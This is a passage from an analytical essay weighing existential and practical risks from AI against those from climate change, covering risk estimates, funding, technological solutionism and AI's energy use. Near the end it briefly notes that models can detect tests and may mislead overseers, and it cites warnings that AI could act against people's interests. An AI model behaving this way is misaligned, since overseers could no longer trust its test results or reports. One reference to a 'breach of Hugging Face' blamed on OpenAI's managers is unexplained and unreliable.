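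The result depends on which hazards warming makes worse. Nuclear war is the most obvious candidate, but Ord puts the existential risk from it at only 1 in 1,000, so even doubling it would add just 0.1 percentage points. Most of his total comes from AI and engineered pandemics. For warming to add 0.8 points, it would have to raise those risks too, perhaps because frightened or hostile governments would take more risks with technology. If warming did not affect AI risk, it would have to raise the risk from everything else by about an eighth. The indirect figure for climate change is therefore large mostly because Ord's estimates for other technologies are high, and a critic who rejects those estimates has to reduce the indirect figure too.

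AI can also be a risk factor. Ord points out that language models could help more people learn to make dangerous viruses. If AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, by a tenth (also an invented figure), that would add 0.3 percentage points. Counting indirect effects for both hazards would therefore narrow the gap in Ord's table without closing it. Climate change would have to be behind 60% of all existential risk to contribute ten percentage points, as AI does directly.

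Even if climate change greatly raises the risk of other catastrophes, cutting emissions may also not be the best way to prevent them. A commenter on the forum post *Climate change problem profile* quotes 80,000 Hours' view that working directly on such threats is more important than reducing the upstream problems that worsen them, and asks for the reasons. One reason might be that a nuclear weapons treaty lowers the chance of nuclear war whatever its cause, while limiting warming removes only one cause among many. But limiting warming also lowers several risks at once and prevents a great deal of ordinary suffering.

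### Four institutional rankings

Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation published the closest institutional equivalent of Ord's table, *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They looked for risks with an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Drawing on published studies, they put the probability of such an impact at 0.01% for extreme climate change over 200 years, and at 0 to 10% for AI over 100 years. At the top of that range, AI is at least a thousand times as likely as climate change to end civilisation, and at the bottom it poses no such risk. The range reflects how little they knew about the risk from AI, and it is too wide to show which risk is greater.

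RAND, an American research organisation, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 for the Department of Homeland Security, after Congress asked for such a study. The report covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, but does not rank them in a single order of probability. It concludes that the risks from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes are steady, while the other four have been increasing or could increase in the coming decade. It treats AI largely as something that could amplify the other dangers, rather than as a hazard of its own.

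The British government's National Risk Register covers emergencies that could strike the United Kingdom. Officials and their advisers describe a reasonable worst case for each of nearly 90 risks and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. They look two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. On the scale for fatalities, more than 1,000 deaths puts a risk at the highest level of impact. Floods, heatwaves and cyberattacks are on the grid, but climate change and AI have no entries of their own because the government treats both as chronic risks, which it analyses separately. The register helps hospitals and local councils prepare for the next few years, and it can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction.

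For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and other organisations. They rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. Extreme weather ranked fourth over two years and first over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

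| Ranking | Who judged | What they compared | Period | AI and climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | One philosopher | Chance of an existential catastrophe | 100 years | AI 100 times as likely |
| Global Challenges Foundation (2015) | Two authors, using published studies | Chance of extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years, or 200 for climate change | AI 0–10%, climate change 0.01% |
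| RAND (2024) | RAND researchers | How global catastrophic risks are changing | Mainly the coming decade | No order; both may increase |
| UK National Risk Register | Officials and advisers | Worst-case emergencies in the UK | Two or five years | Neither is a single entry |
| World Economic Forum (2026) | About 1,300 leaders and experts | Severity of harm to the world | Two and ten years | Extreme weather 4th, then 1st; AI 30th, then 5th |

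These rankings hardly contradict each other. Extreme weather is almost certain to do serious damage in the next ten years, so a business leader can put it first and still agree with Ord that AI is more likely to end humanity. The World Economic Forum also divides the hazards differently, listing biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's systems separately from extreme weather, and misinformation separately from AI. A hazard can rank lower in such a list simply because the organisers split it into several parts.

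The choice of period also favours some harms over others. According to *Climate change and longtermism*, the sea will most likely rise by 75 centimetres this century on current policy, but by 10 metres over 10,000 years. A ten-year survey covers almost none of that rise, and Ord's hundred-year period covers less than a tenth. People would have time to move, so leaving out the later rise may not change an estimate of extinction risk much. It would matter far more in an estimate of everything that future people stand to lose.

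### From the size of a risk to its priority

Ord's figures estimate the size of each risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that they do not show how neglected a problem is or how much anyone can do about it. 80,000 Hours bases its career advice on all three considerations, which it calls scale, neglectedness and solvability. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord takes a similar approach in the book when he considers how the world should divide its efforts among existential risks.

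The three factors are parts of one calculation. The good that an extra dollar does is:

(good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first term is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving problem A would remove 10 percentage points of existential risk and solving problem B would remove 1. The world spends $200 million a year on A and $10 billion on B, so an extra $10 million is a 5% increase for A but only 0.1% for B. If 1% more resources solves the same share of either problem, the money does 10 × 50 = 500 times as much good on A as on B. It does equal good on both if 1% more resources solves a share of A only 1/500 as large as the share of B it would solve.

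Actual spending on the two risks is difficult to compare. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had made for potential risks from AI up to December 2021. That total covers several years, and not all of the grants concerned existential risk. The research group Climate Policy Initiative estimated worldwide climate finance at about $1.9 trillion in 2023 alone.

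Dividing one number by the other would exaggerate the gap. The climate total includes commercial investment in power stations and electric cars, much of which investors would make for profit anyway. Very little of it is meant to prevent human extinction. The AI total leaves out safety work inside AI companies, which seldom publish what they spend on it. Comparing donations is fairer. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that in 2023 foundations and individuals gave roughly $9 billion to $16 billion for cutting emissions. AI safety still looks far more neglected on this comparison, although its funding has grown since Cremer and Kemp made their count.

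A problem may receive little money because donors have overlooked it or because nobody knows what to fund, so neglect alone does not show that more money would help. In the formula, very low tractability (the second term) can cancel any advantage from neglect (the third). This is a serious concern for AI, since researchers disagree about whether current safety methods would work on systems more capable than people, and some safety research might speed up AI development by making AI more useful.

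Further work on a well-funded problem can also be worthwhile. Ord notes that before COVID-19 no vaccine had taken less than ten years to develop, but several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. A danger can even become more neglected while it grows. The MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and it withdrew at a time when Ord thought the risk of nuclear war was rising. The gap it left may be a good opportunity for other donors, but only if the organisations that lost the money had been achieving something.

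A higher estimate of existential risk does not necessarily strengthen the case for reducing it either. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this by extending a model that Ord helped to develop. In its simplest form, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then:

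v × (1 − r) / r

Humanity can expect five more centuries if Ord's risk of 1 in 6 applies to every century, and 999 if the risk is 1 in 1,000. In both cases, halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century's worth of value. Halving a higher risk removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel out.

Ord avoids this result by expecting the risk to fall permanently to a low level once humanity has survived its present dangers. Thorstad doubts that it will. If he is right, AI can still be a better target than climate change, because cutting a large risk by a tenth removes more risk than cutting a small one by a tenth. But protecting the distant future would no longer outweigh everything else, so this century's deaths and damage would count for much more in the choice between the two. That strengthens the case for prioritising climate change, which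 is already killing people.

### How improbable a catastrophe must be to be ignored

These rankings don't show how small a risk has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before it stops deserving attention. Hospitals reason this way when they check many healthy people for heart attacks to avoid missing one real case. Criminal courts guard against the opposite error because convicting an innocent person is so harmful.

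Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the essay after the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present harms. He objects that the editors, who lacked the expertise to show that the chance of doomsday was small enough to dismiss, dismissed a warning from leading scientists. He does not claim that doomsday will happen. He sees no conflict between addressing present and future harms, since good regulation has to cover both.

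He compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a stricter standard, taken from commercial aviation, for a technology that might kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

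The figure is a risk per flight, while Ord's estimates cover a century, so the two are not directly comparable. Someone who takes 1,000 flights runs a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. A limit for AI would have to specify whether it applied to each new system, each year or the whole development of the technology, and Price does not say which.

The principle is also hard to turn into an exact rule. If a 1 in 100,000 risk was acceptable for a crew of seven, and the limit should fall in proportion to the number of people at risk, the limit for 8 billion people would be about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. Price recognises this difficulty. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging, after a thief who wins every argument by promising or threatening something large enough. Price replies that it is not relevant here, because informed people think an AI disaster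 is far more likely than that.

Beard, Rowe and Fox open *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. His standard and Price's view concern different decisions, although they seem opposed. It makes sense to require strong evidence before believing that a catastrophe is coming or accepting very costly measures against it, but much weaker evidence is enough to justify an investigation, which costs little and might reveal that the danger is small.

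Price's argument may also hold even if nobody can give the probabilities. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on world politics, argues that both subjects involve deep uncertainty as well as calculable risk, partly because no physical law predicts what people will do. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a ratio of 100 to 1 between the risks of AI and climate change, but a poor reason to ignore either risk, since not knowing the probability of a catastrophe is different from knowing that the probability is tiny.

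Price does not discuss climate change, but the principle applies to it equally. Ord's climate estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century is 10,000 times the aviation figure, and Halstead's 1 in 100,000 is 100 times it. The most sceptical calculation for AI in this dispute, 1 in 2,000, is 5,000 times the aviation figure. A government that adopted the principle would have to investigate both hazards, and would need another way to decide how much to spend on each.

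## Technological solutionism and the claim that AI will solve climate change

Some technology executives think AI will solve climate change, so nobody has to choose between the two hazards. If they are right, slowing AI development to make it safer or to save electricity would also delay the remedy for warming. Critics call this technological solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that a new tool will solve. Engineers and their critics had much the same argument in the 1960s about nuclear power and birth control.

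### Weinberg's technological fix

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that social problems are harder than technical ones because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, organising the work was simple by comparison. Weinberg therefore wondered how many social problems engineers could get around with technology that works even if people don't change their behaviour.

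A safer car, for example, protects drunk drivers who ignore campaigns against drink-driving. Once fitted, an intrauterine device (IUD) prevents pregnancy without requiring a woman to remember a daily pill. Weinberg even credited the hydrogen bomb with keeping the peace, because it frightened leaders whom religion had not made good. For water shortages, he proposed nuclear plants to desalinate seawater, so that Californians could keep their lawns and swimming pools without taking other people's water.

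His forecasts were partly right. Large desalination plants spread along dry coasts, but few run on nuclear power, and their water is still too expensive for most crops. India's IUD campaign, which he cited as promising, faltered within a few years. The device prevented pregnancies, but many women had pain and bleeding and got little follow-up care, and the programme also needed clinics, nurses and trust to succeed.

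Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads Weinberg as hinting that engineers might eventually supplant social scientists and perhaps lawmakers. But Weinberg ended his 1966 article more modestly. He conceded that technical fixes are incomplete and tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology will never replace social engineering, though it can "buy time" and give reformers more options.

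This modest version suits climate change well. Persuading billions of people to use less energy is very difficult, whereas cheap clean power lets them cut emissions without intending to. It may also make diplomacy easier. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the political case: climate negotiations are usually about sharing the burden of emissions cuts, but if clean energy becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share.

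### Morozov's critique

The writer Evgeny Morozov borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning for his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He objects first that solutionists redefine complicated situations as neat problems that their new tools can solve. For example, online courses look like a solution for education if its purpose is to pass on facts, but much less so if students are meant to learn to think critically, which seems to depend on personal contact with teachers.

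Defining a problem as technical also hides political choices. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, Morozov criticised using apps to regulate citizens instead of laws to regulate industries. If people count their own calories, food companies can print the numbers on the packet and feel no duty to use less sugar. Quick fixes can therefore weaken support for more demanding reforms, especially when administrators want to save money.

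Solutionists overlook side effects. Morozov thinks they often try to remove inefficiency or ambiguity that had some benefit, and that this can do more harm than the original problem.

Climate policy could follow the same steps. A government that defines warming as a shortage of clean technology will fund research, while one that defines it as a conflict with fossil fuel companies will withdraw permits and subsidies. AI can speed up the research, but closing a coal mine still requires someone to overrule its owners and find other work for the miners. If the government adopts only the technical definition, it may never close the mine.

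Schüll objected that people have always solved problems with tools. She also pressed Morozov about the time-locked safe where he shut his phone and internet cable so he could write. He admitted that one could call the safe a private technical fix that left the larger system unchanged, but defended it by saying he used the time to criticise such fixes. Powell (2013), in *Book review*, found Morozov's critique superficial.

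Morozov does not oppose all technology, and he names climate change among the problems that demand immediate action. His argument offers useful checks on a proposal, but calling a proposal solutionist does not show that it will fail. Solar panels, for example, cut emissions even though they are a technical response to a partly political problem.

### Three rules for technical fixes

In a 2008 article in *Nature*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting which technological fixes will work. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, summarises them. First, the technology must embody most of the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. Second, people must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute. Third, research must improve a standard technical core that already exists.

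Their main example contrasts vaccination with teaching children to read. Vaccines work reliably even in an American health care system they called "notoriously dysfunctional", because the effect comes mostly from the injection itself. No method of teaching reading is as effective, because the results depend so much on the teacher, the child and the school.

| Rule | Vaccines | Solar power | AI for the climate |
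|---|---|---|---|
| The technology does most of the work | Yes. The injection protects people even where hospitals are poor. | Mostly, for daytime electricity. Night-time supply needs storage or other sources. | Seldom. AI may suggest a better cement, but someone must still make and sell it. |
| People can agree on the effect | Yes. Cases and deaths fall. | Yes. Meters show the output, and buyers know the price. | Often not. Savings depend on a guess about what would have happened without AI. |
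| Research improves an existing core | Yes. The first vaccine is over two centuries old. | Yes. Engineers have improved the silicon cell since the 1950s. | Partly. Good forecasting programs exist, but no standard way to turn them into lower emissions. |

Solar power meets the rules for only part of the problem. In *Three tough truths about climate* (2025), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates attributes 28% of global emissions to electricity. He thinks eliminating more than half of those emissions would require sources that run around the clock, such as nuclear power. Steel, cement, cattle and aircraft need other solutions.

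AI meets the first rule least well, because most of its climate uses improve some other technology. A weather forecast helps a grid operator run fewer gas plants only if the grid has enough wind or solar power to use instead. The forecast can still be useful, but its benefit depends on investments and regulations that AI does not provide.

The rules don't cover cost. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air satisfied the rules better than efforts to transform the energy system did. These machines act directly on the cause of warming, and anyone can weigh the gas they capture. Eighteen years later, the machines remove only a tiny fraction of the 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year, mainly because removal is expensive. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) recast the rules as a screening procedure within a wider process of choosing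 technologies, which leaves room to consider cost later.

### What Schmidt and Altman claim

In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke about AI's energy needs at a conference held by a think tank he funds, as Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* notes. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that he thought the world would miss its climate goals in any case because "we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he expected AI's demand for power to outweigh any gains in efficiency.

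Schmidt's first premise is plausible, since current policies lead to warming well past the agreed limits. His conclusion does not follow from it, because each additional tonne of emissions causes some warming whether or not the world has met its target. Gates, who is also optimistic about technology, writes that every tenth of a degree prevented is "hugely beneficial". Schmidt also considers only two options, constraining AI or betting on it, but a government could instead let companies build data centres on condition that they pay for new clean power.

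Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. That is a reason to check Schmidt's argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a grander prediction in September 2024. His essay *The Intelligence Age*, which Siegler quotes at length, lists "fixing the climate" with establishing a space colony and discovering "all of physics" among the triumphs that will eventually be commonplace. Altman gives two reasons, "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports his estimate of how soon superintelligence could arrive. Three thousand days from the essay would be late 2032.

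James Temple, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, replied that nobody is in a position to promise that AI will solve climate change. Temple (2024) argues that anyone who makes this promise misunderstands climate change, which new technology alone cannot solve, and makes AI's current electricity use seem unimportant.

Even an extremely capable inventor would have to replace existing equipment, which is slow. Coal plants often run for 40 years, and owners seldom close them early without compensation or a legal order. Suppose inventing a new power source takes 10 years and building enough of it to replace the old plants takes another 30. If AI cut the invention to one year, the whole process would take 31 years instead of 40. AI might also speed up construction by designing plants that are quicker to build or robots to build them. Altman's prediction could come true soon only if this happened,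 and faster construction depends on land, permits and money as well as intelligence.

### Bill Gates's two essays

Gates has made neither of these claims. In his October 2025 essay, he wrote that climate change will have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He expected 2 to 3 degrees of warming by 2100 and thought people would be able to live and thrive in most places. The essay mentions AI only briefly, as one reason he was confident that new clean technologies would be ready in time.

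Gates's main argument is about how to spend limited aid. He cites a Climate Impact Lab experiment in which projected climate deaths fell by more than half when researchers accounted for the expected economic growth of poor countries. He infers that faster growth would save even more people. This is plausible, because richer people can afford air conditioning and imported food, but growth that relies on coal would also add to warming. His warning against putting emissions above everything else is easier to accept. He describes a poor country where harvests collapsed and food prices soared after the government banned synthetic fertilisers to cut emissions.

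The geographer Mike Hulme agreed that the risk is real but "not existential" in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'* (2025). In *Climate Gates*, McKibben argued that Gates was wrong to publish the essay because the political reaction was so predictable. President Trump announced that he had won the war on the "Climate Change Hoax", although Gates had written nothing of the kind. The essay is also open to a more direct objection. Gates uses expected temperatures and falling costs to support his statement about humanity's survival, but these provide little information about the small chance of much worse outcomes.

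In August 2026 Gates published another essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that he wants the world to make addressing AI's risks its "top priority". Comic Sands' *Bill Gates Warns Rise Of AI Will Be One Of The Most* (2026) reports that he is most concerned about lost jobs, harm by criminals and damage to children's development, but that he also warns that AI models could act against people's interests and that "we could lose control". Most of these dangers are not existential, so prioritizing them does not imply that he expects AI to end humanity.

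Gates's remedies for climate change and AI differ more than his predictions about them do. For climate change he mainly recommends what Weinberg called a technological fix, through inventions that make clean products as cheap as dirty ones. For AI he proposes what Weinberg called social engineering, through new institutions, jobs reserved for humans and a different balance of taxes on labour and capital. GeekWire reports that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but does not expect one.

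### How a promise can delay emissions cuts

Promises of future technology, even sincere ones, can do harm by weakening efforts to cut emissions today. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence. For example, a government might expect AI to save 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, and therefore drop other measures that would have saved 40 million. If AI saves the full 100 million, annual emissions will be 60 million tonnes lower than if the government had kept those measures and not used AI. If AI saves only 20 million, they will be 20 million tonnes higher.

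Most of the evidence concerns machines and plantations that would remove carbon dioxide from the air. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced climate policy since the early 1990s. They found that a series of promises, including nuclear power, carbon capture at power stations and later large-scale removal, each made a target look achievable without drastic emissions cuts at the time. In another 2020 paper, McLaren estimated that reliance on carbon removal could add up to 1.4°C of warming. That figure combines the high ends of several rough estimates, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

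Technological promises and delays in climate action occurred together, but the history can't show how much governments would have done without the promises, because cheap coal and reluctant voters also gave them reasons to wait.

Experiments have tested whether learning about climate technologies weakens people's commitment to cutting emissions, with conflicting results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about carbon removal could slightly reduce Americans' support for cutting emissions, because climate change then seemed less threatening. In a study of more than 650 Germans, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then spent more of their money on carbon offsets, perhaps because the proposal alarmed them. Private choices like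 these may also differ from those of a finance minister, who can use a distant technology to justify a smaller budget today.

Neither experiment was about AI. Schmidt's remark openly expresses the reasoning behind mitigation deterrence, but one executive's opinion does not show that any government has cut emissions less because of it.

### Projected savings and actual electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total. It later estimated that they used about 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. The agency projects about 945 TWh for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. That would require growth of 14% a year from 2025, while growth of 17% a year would lead to about 1,060 TWh. These totals cover all data centres, not only those used for AI, but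 AI is driving much of the growth.

Harlan cites a United Nations University institute's projection that by 2030 AI data centres would use three times as much electricity as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh combined. Those three countries have about 650 million people in total.

The emissions of the largest companies have risen too. Elsayed-Ali (2025) puts the increases at 48% for Google and 29% for Microsoft. Google's figure covers 2019 to 2023 and Microsoft's covers 2020 to 2023, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both include emissions from making the steel, concrete and chips in new buildings. Google had planned to run on carbon-free energy by 2030, and Microsoft had planned to remove more carbon than it emits by then, but Harlan reports that both companies' emissions are still rising.

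Two studies have estimated how much AI could cut emissions. The IEA estimated that emissions in 2035 would be 1.4 billion tonnes lower if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, such as programs that control heating or find faults in machines. The agency warned that nothing currently ensures adoption on that scale, and that the total effect could be marginal without better data, skills and regulation.

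In *Green and intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated a larger saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 across three sectors. AI would save about 1.8 billion tonnes in electricity generation, partly by getting more power out of wind and solar plants, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion in road transport. The remaining 0.9 to 3 billion would come from meat and dairy, if AI helped companies develop substitutes that people wanted to eat.

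Nearly all the uncertainty in Stern and colleagues' range is therefore about food. AI may well help a company find a protein that tastes like beef, but that would not persuade farmers to give up their herds or governments to stop subsidising livestock farming. Stern and colleagues also assume that new products will spread quickly after a slow start, as successful technologies have, which ignores the technologies that never spread.

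| | So far | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of data centres | 415 TWh in 2024, 485 TWh in 2025 | About 945 TWh in 2030 |
| Emissions from that electricity | About 0.18 billion tonnes in 2024 | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes in 2035 (IEA) |
| Emissions saved through AI | No worldwide measurement | 1.4 billion tonnes (IEA) or 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes (Stern) in 2035 |

If AI delivers the projected 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions savings, they will be much larger than the emissions from its electricity use. On the IEA's figures, the extra emissions from data centres by 2035 are between 0.12 and 0.32 billion tonnes, so AI would need to achieve only 9% to 23% of the projected savings to offset them. However, AI is already using electricity, while most of the savings have only been modelled.

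Researchers and companies have measured some savings in particular places. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. The electricity use of those data centres still roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, as the company ran more and larger computers. The software saved energy compared with what the same computers would have needed without it, but total emissions can rise despite such savings, so a company's list of successful projects is weak evidence of its overall effect on the climate.

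The full projected savings would also fall well short of solving climate change. If AI saved 1.4 billion tonnes every year from 2035 to 2100, the total would be 91 billion tonnes. UNEP's rule of thumb is that 200 billion tonnes add about 0.1°C, so this would prevent roughly 0.05°C of warming. Savings at the top of Stern's range would prevent about 0.18°C, treating methane as carbon dioxide. That would be valuable, but warming under current policies is projected to reach 2.6 to 2.8°C.

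Cheap solar power, batteries and electric cars have probably done more than AI to change the outlook. Gates notes that the IEA once expected carbon dioxide emissions of 50 billion tonnes a year by 2040 and now expects 30 billion. That drop of 20 billion tonnes is far larger than either study's estimate for AI, though it too is a change in a projection rather than a measured fall in emissions.

### Accepting one risk to remove another

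A more ambitious argument is that the danger from advanced AI is worth accepting because AI would remove other dangers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that if people are going to develop several dangerous technologies, it may be better to develop superintelligence first, because it could protect them from the others. Climate change is a weak reason to accept the danger from AI. If only existential risk counts, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is right, ending that risk completely would justify at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk from AI. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10, a hundred times his estimate for climate change.

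Counting climate change as a risk factor raises the limit, but not enough. If warming added a twentieth to the total existential risk, which is an invented figure, ending both its direct and indirect effects would justify about 0.9 points.

The trade looks much better if AI could remove every other existential risk as well. The risks other than AI in Ord's table total about 8.7%. If AI ended all of them, humanity would still face the 10% risk from AI, which is slightly higher than the risk without AI. Ord's figures are far too rough for a difference of 1.3 points to show which world is safer. However, if AI removed only half of the other risks, humanity would clearly be worse off on his numbers.

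Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing kinds of AI could also increase other existential risks, for example if states race to develop AI and stop cooperating on other dangers. They agree that AI could be a powerful tool against existential risks, but do not estimate its net effect.

In practice, the choice is usually between building advanced AI sooner and building it later. If the 8.7% is spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years means accepting about 0.9 percentage points of other risks that AI might have prevented, including about 0.01 percentage points from climate change. The delay is worthwhile if ten years of safety research and regulation would lower the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.1%. Someone who doubts that the extra time would help should prefer to go ahead, provided they are confident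 that AI would remove the other risks.

Counting ordinary deaths gives AI more room. Daniel Bressler estimated in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) that climate change could cause 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4°C, which is more than current policies imply. Suppose AI prevented all of them and also removed Ord's 0.1% risk, and suppose for simplicity that every existential catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive. The largest acceptable increase in AI risk, x, is then given by:

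x × 8 billion = 83 million + (0.001 × 8 billion) = 91 million

So x is about 1.1%, which is eleven times the limit for existential risk alone but about a ninth of Ord's figure for AI. If 100 billion future people also count, and the 83 million deaths do not change how many of them there will be, the limit falls to about 0.18%.

Medicine provides a stronger argument for taking the risk. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent or greatly delay a tenth of those deaths each year for 50 years, it would save 300 million people, which equals the expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive from 3.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone with a very low estimate of AI risk, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, could reasonably accept that risk for such benefits if future generations did not count.

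But these calculations assume that the benefits come from the same systems as the danger, which is mostly untrue for the climate. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes would come from applications that exist today. A program that forecasts wind or adjusts a heating system lacks the abilities that Carlsmith's argument depends on, so people can have these savings without building superintelligence. Only benefits as large as those Altman promises require the more dangerous systems, and nobody has estimated how likely those systems are to produce them.

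### Whether technical AI safety is solutionist too

Critics make a similar charge against researchers who hope to make AI safe by technical means alone. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count or whose values AI should follow. Aligning a system with its owner's wishes does not help the public if the owner wants to dominate or deceive it.

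Morozov had anticipated part of this objection. He told Schüll that lawyers and philosophers who discuss the ethics of algorithms tend to ask how to build an ethical one and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. An alignment researcher can make the same mistake by treating superhuman AI as inevitable and working only on how to control it. Companies benefit from that view because it presents the danger as a problem their own engineers can solve without the companies changing their plans.

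The breach of Hugging Face partly supports the critics, because OpenAI's managers failed to grasp warning signs that staff had noticed weeks earlier. Better monitoring software would have helped, but so would clearer responsibilities and less pressure to continue. A costly safety method also does little good if a careless rival can save money by leaving it out.

Technical safety research does not yet meet Sarewitz and Nelson's rules either. No known method reliably gives a system the aims its makers intended. Models can often detect tests, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. Developers have standard ways of training models to behave well, but these may not work on systems more capable than people. Sarewitz thinks that when research does not meet the rules, its supporters should present it as a long-term search for basic knowledge with a significant chance of failure. By that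 standard, a laboratory should not justify building a dangerous system by promising that its researchers will learn to control it in time.

Safety researchers can reply that part of the problem is technical. Morozov's critique is strongest where people have mistaken a useful human practice for a defect, but nobody gains from an AI system that misleads its overseers. Passing a law also cannot make a system controllable if no engineer knows how to control it. Many of these researchers also want political measures. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the technical problem is far from solved, call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

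Such an agreement would itself need technical work, including ways for inspectors to detect large clusters of chips and check what their owners use them for. It would also give researchers more time, though it is unclear how much they could learn about controlling superhuman systems without building one.

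## Studies of public worry and the charge of distraction

Negotiating a halt to superhuman AI would take time and goodwill that governments might otherwise devote to emissions. Leah Stokes's complaint that AI is taking up everyone's attention is part of a wider charge that talk of extinction through AI distracts from climate change. People who make this charge may mean that the public worries less about warming, that donors and governments spend less on it, or that politicians give it less time. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Voters can stay just as worried about warming while their government drops a climate bill to make room for an AI bill, and a foundation can move its grants without any change in public worry.

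Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The *Nature* editors whom Price answered took this view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain did too, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Researchers have tested this charge more directly than the charge about climate change.

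### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* dates her phrase "finite pool of worry" to 2006, but the idea goes back to a chapter she published in 1997. Studies after the 2008 financial crisis seemed to support her proposal. As people worried more about the economy, some began to doubt that climate change was real or severe.

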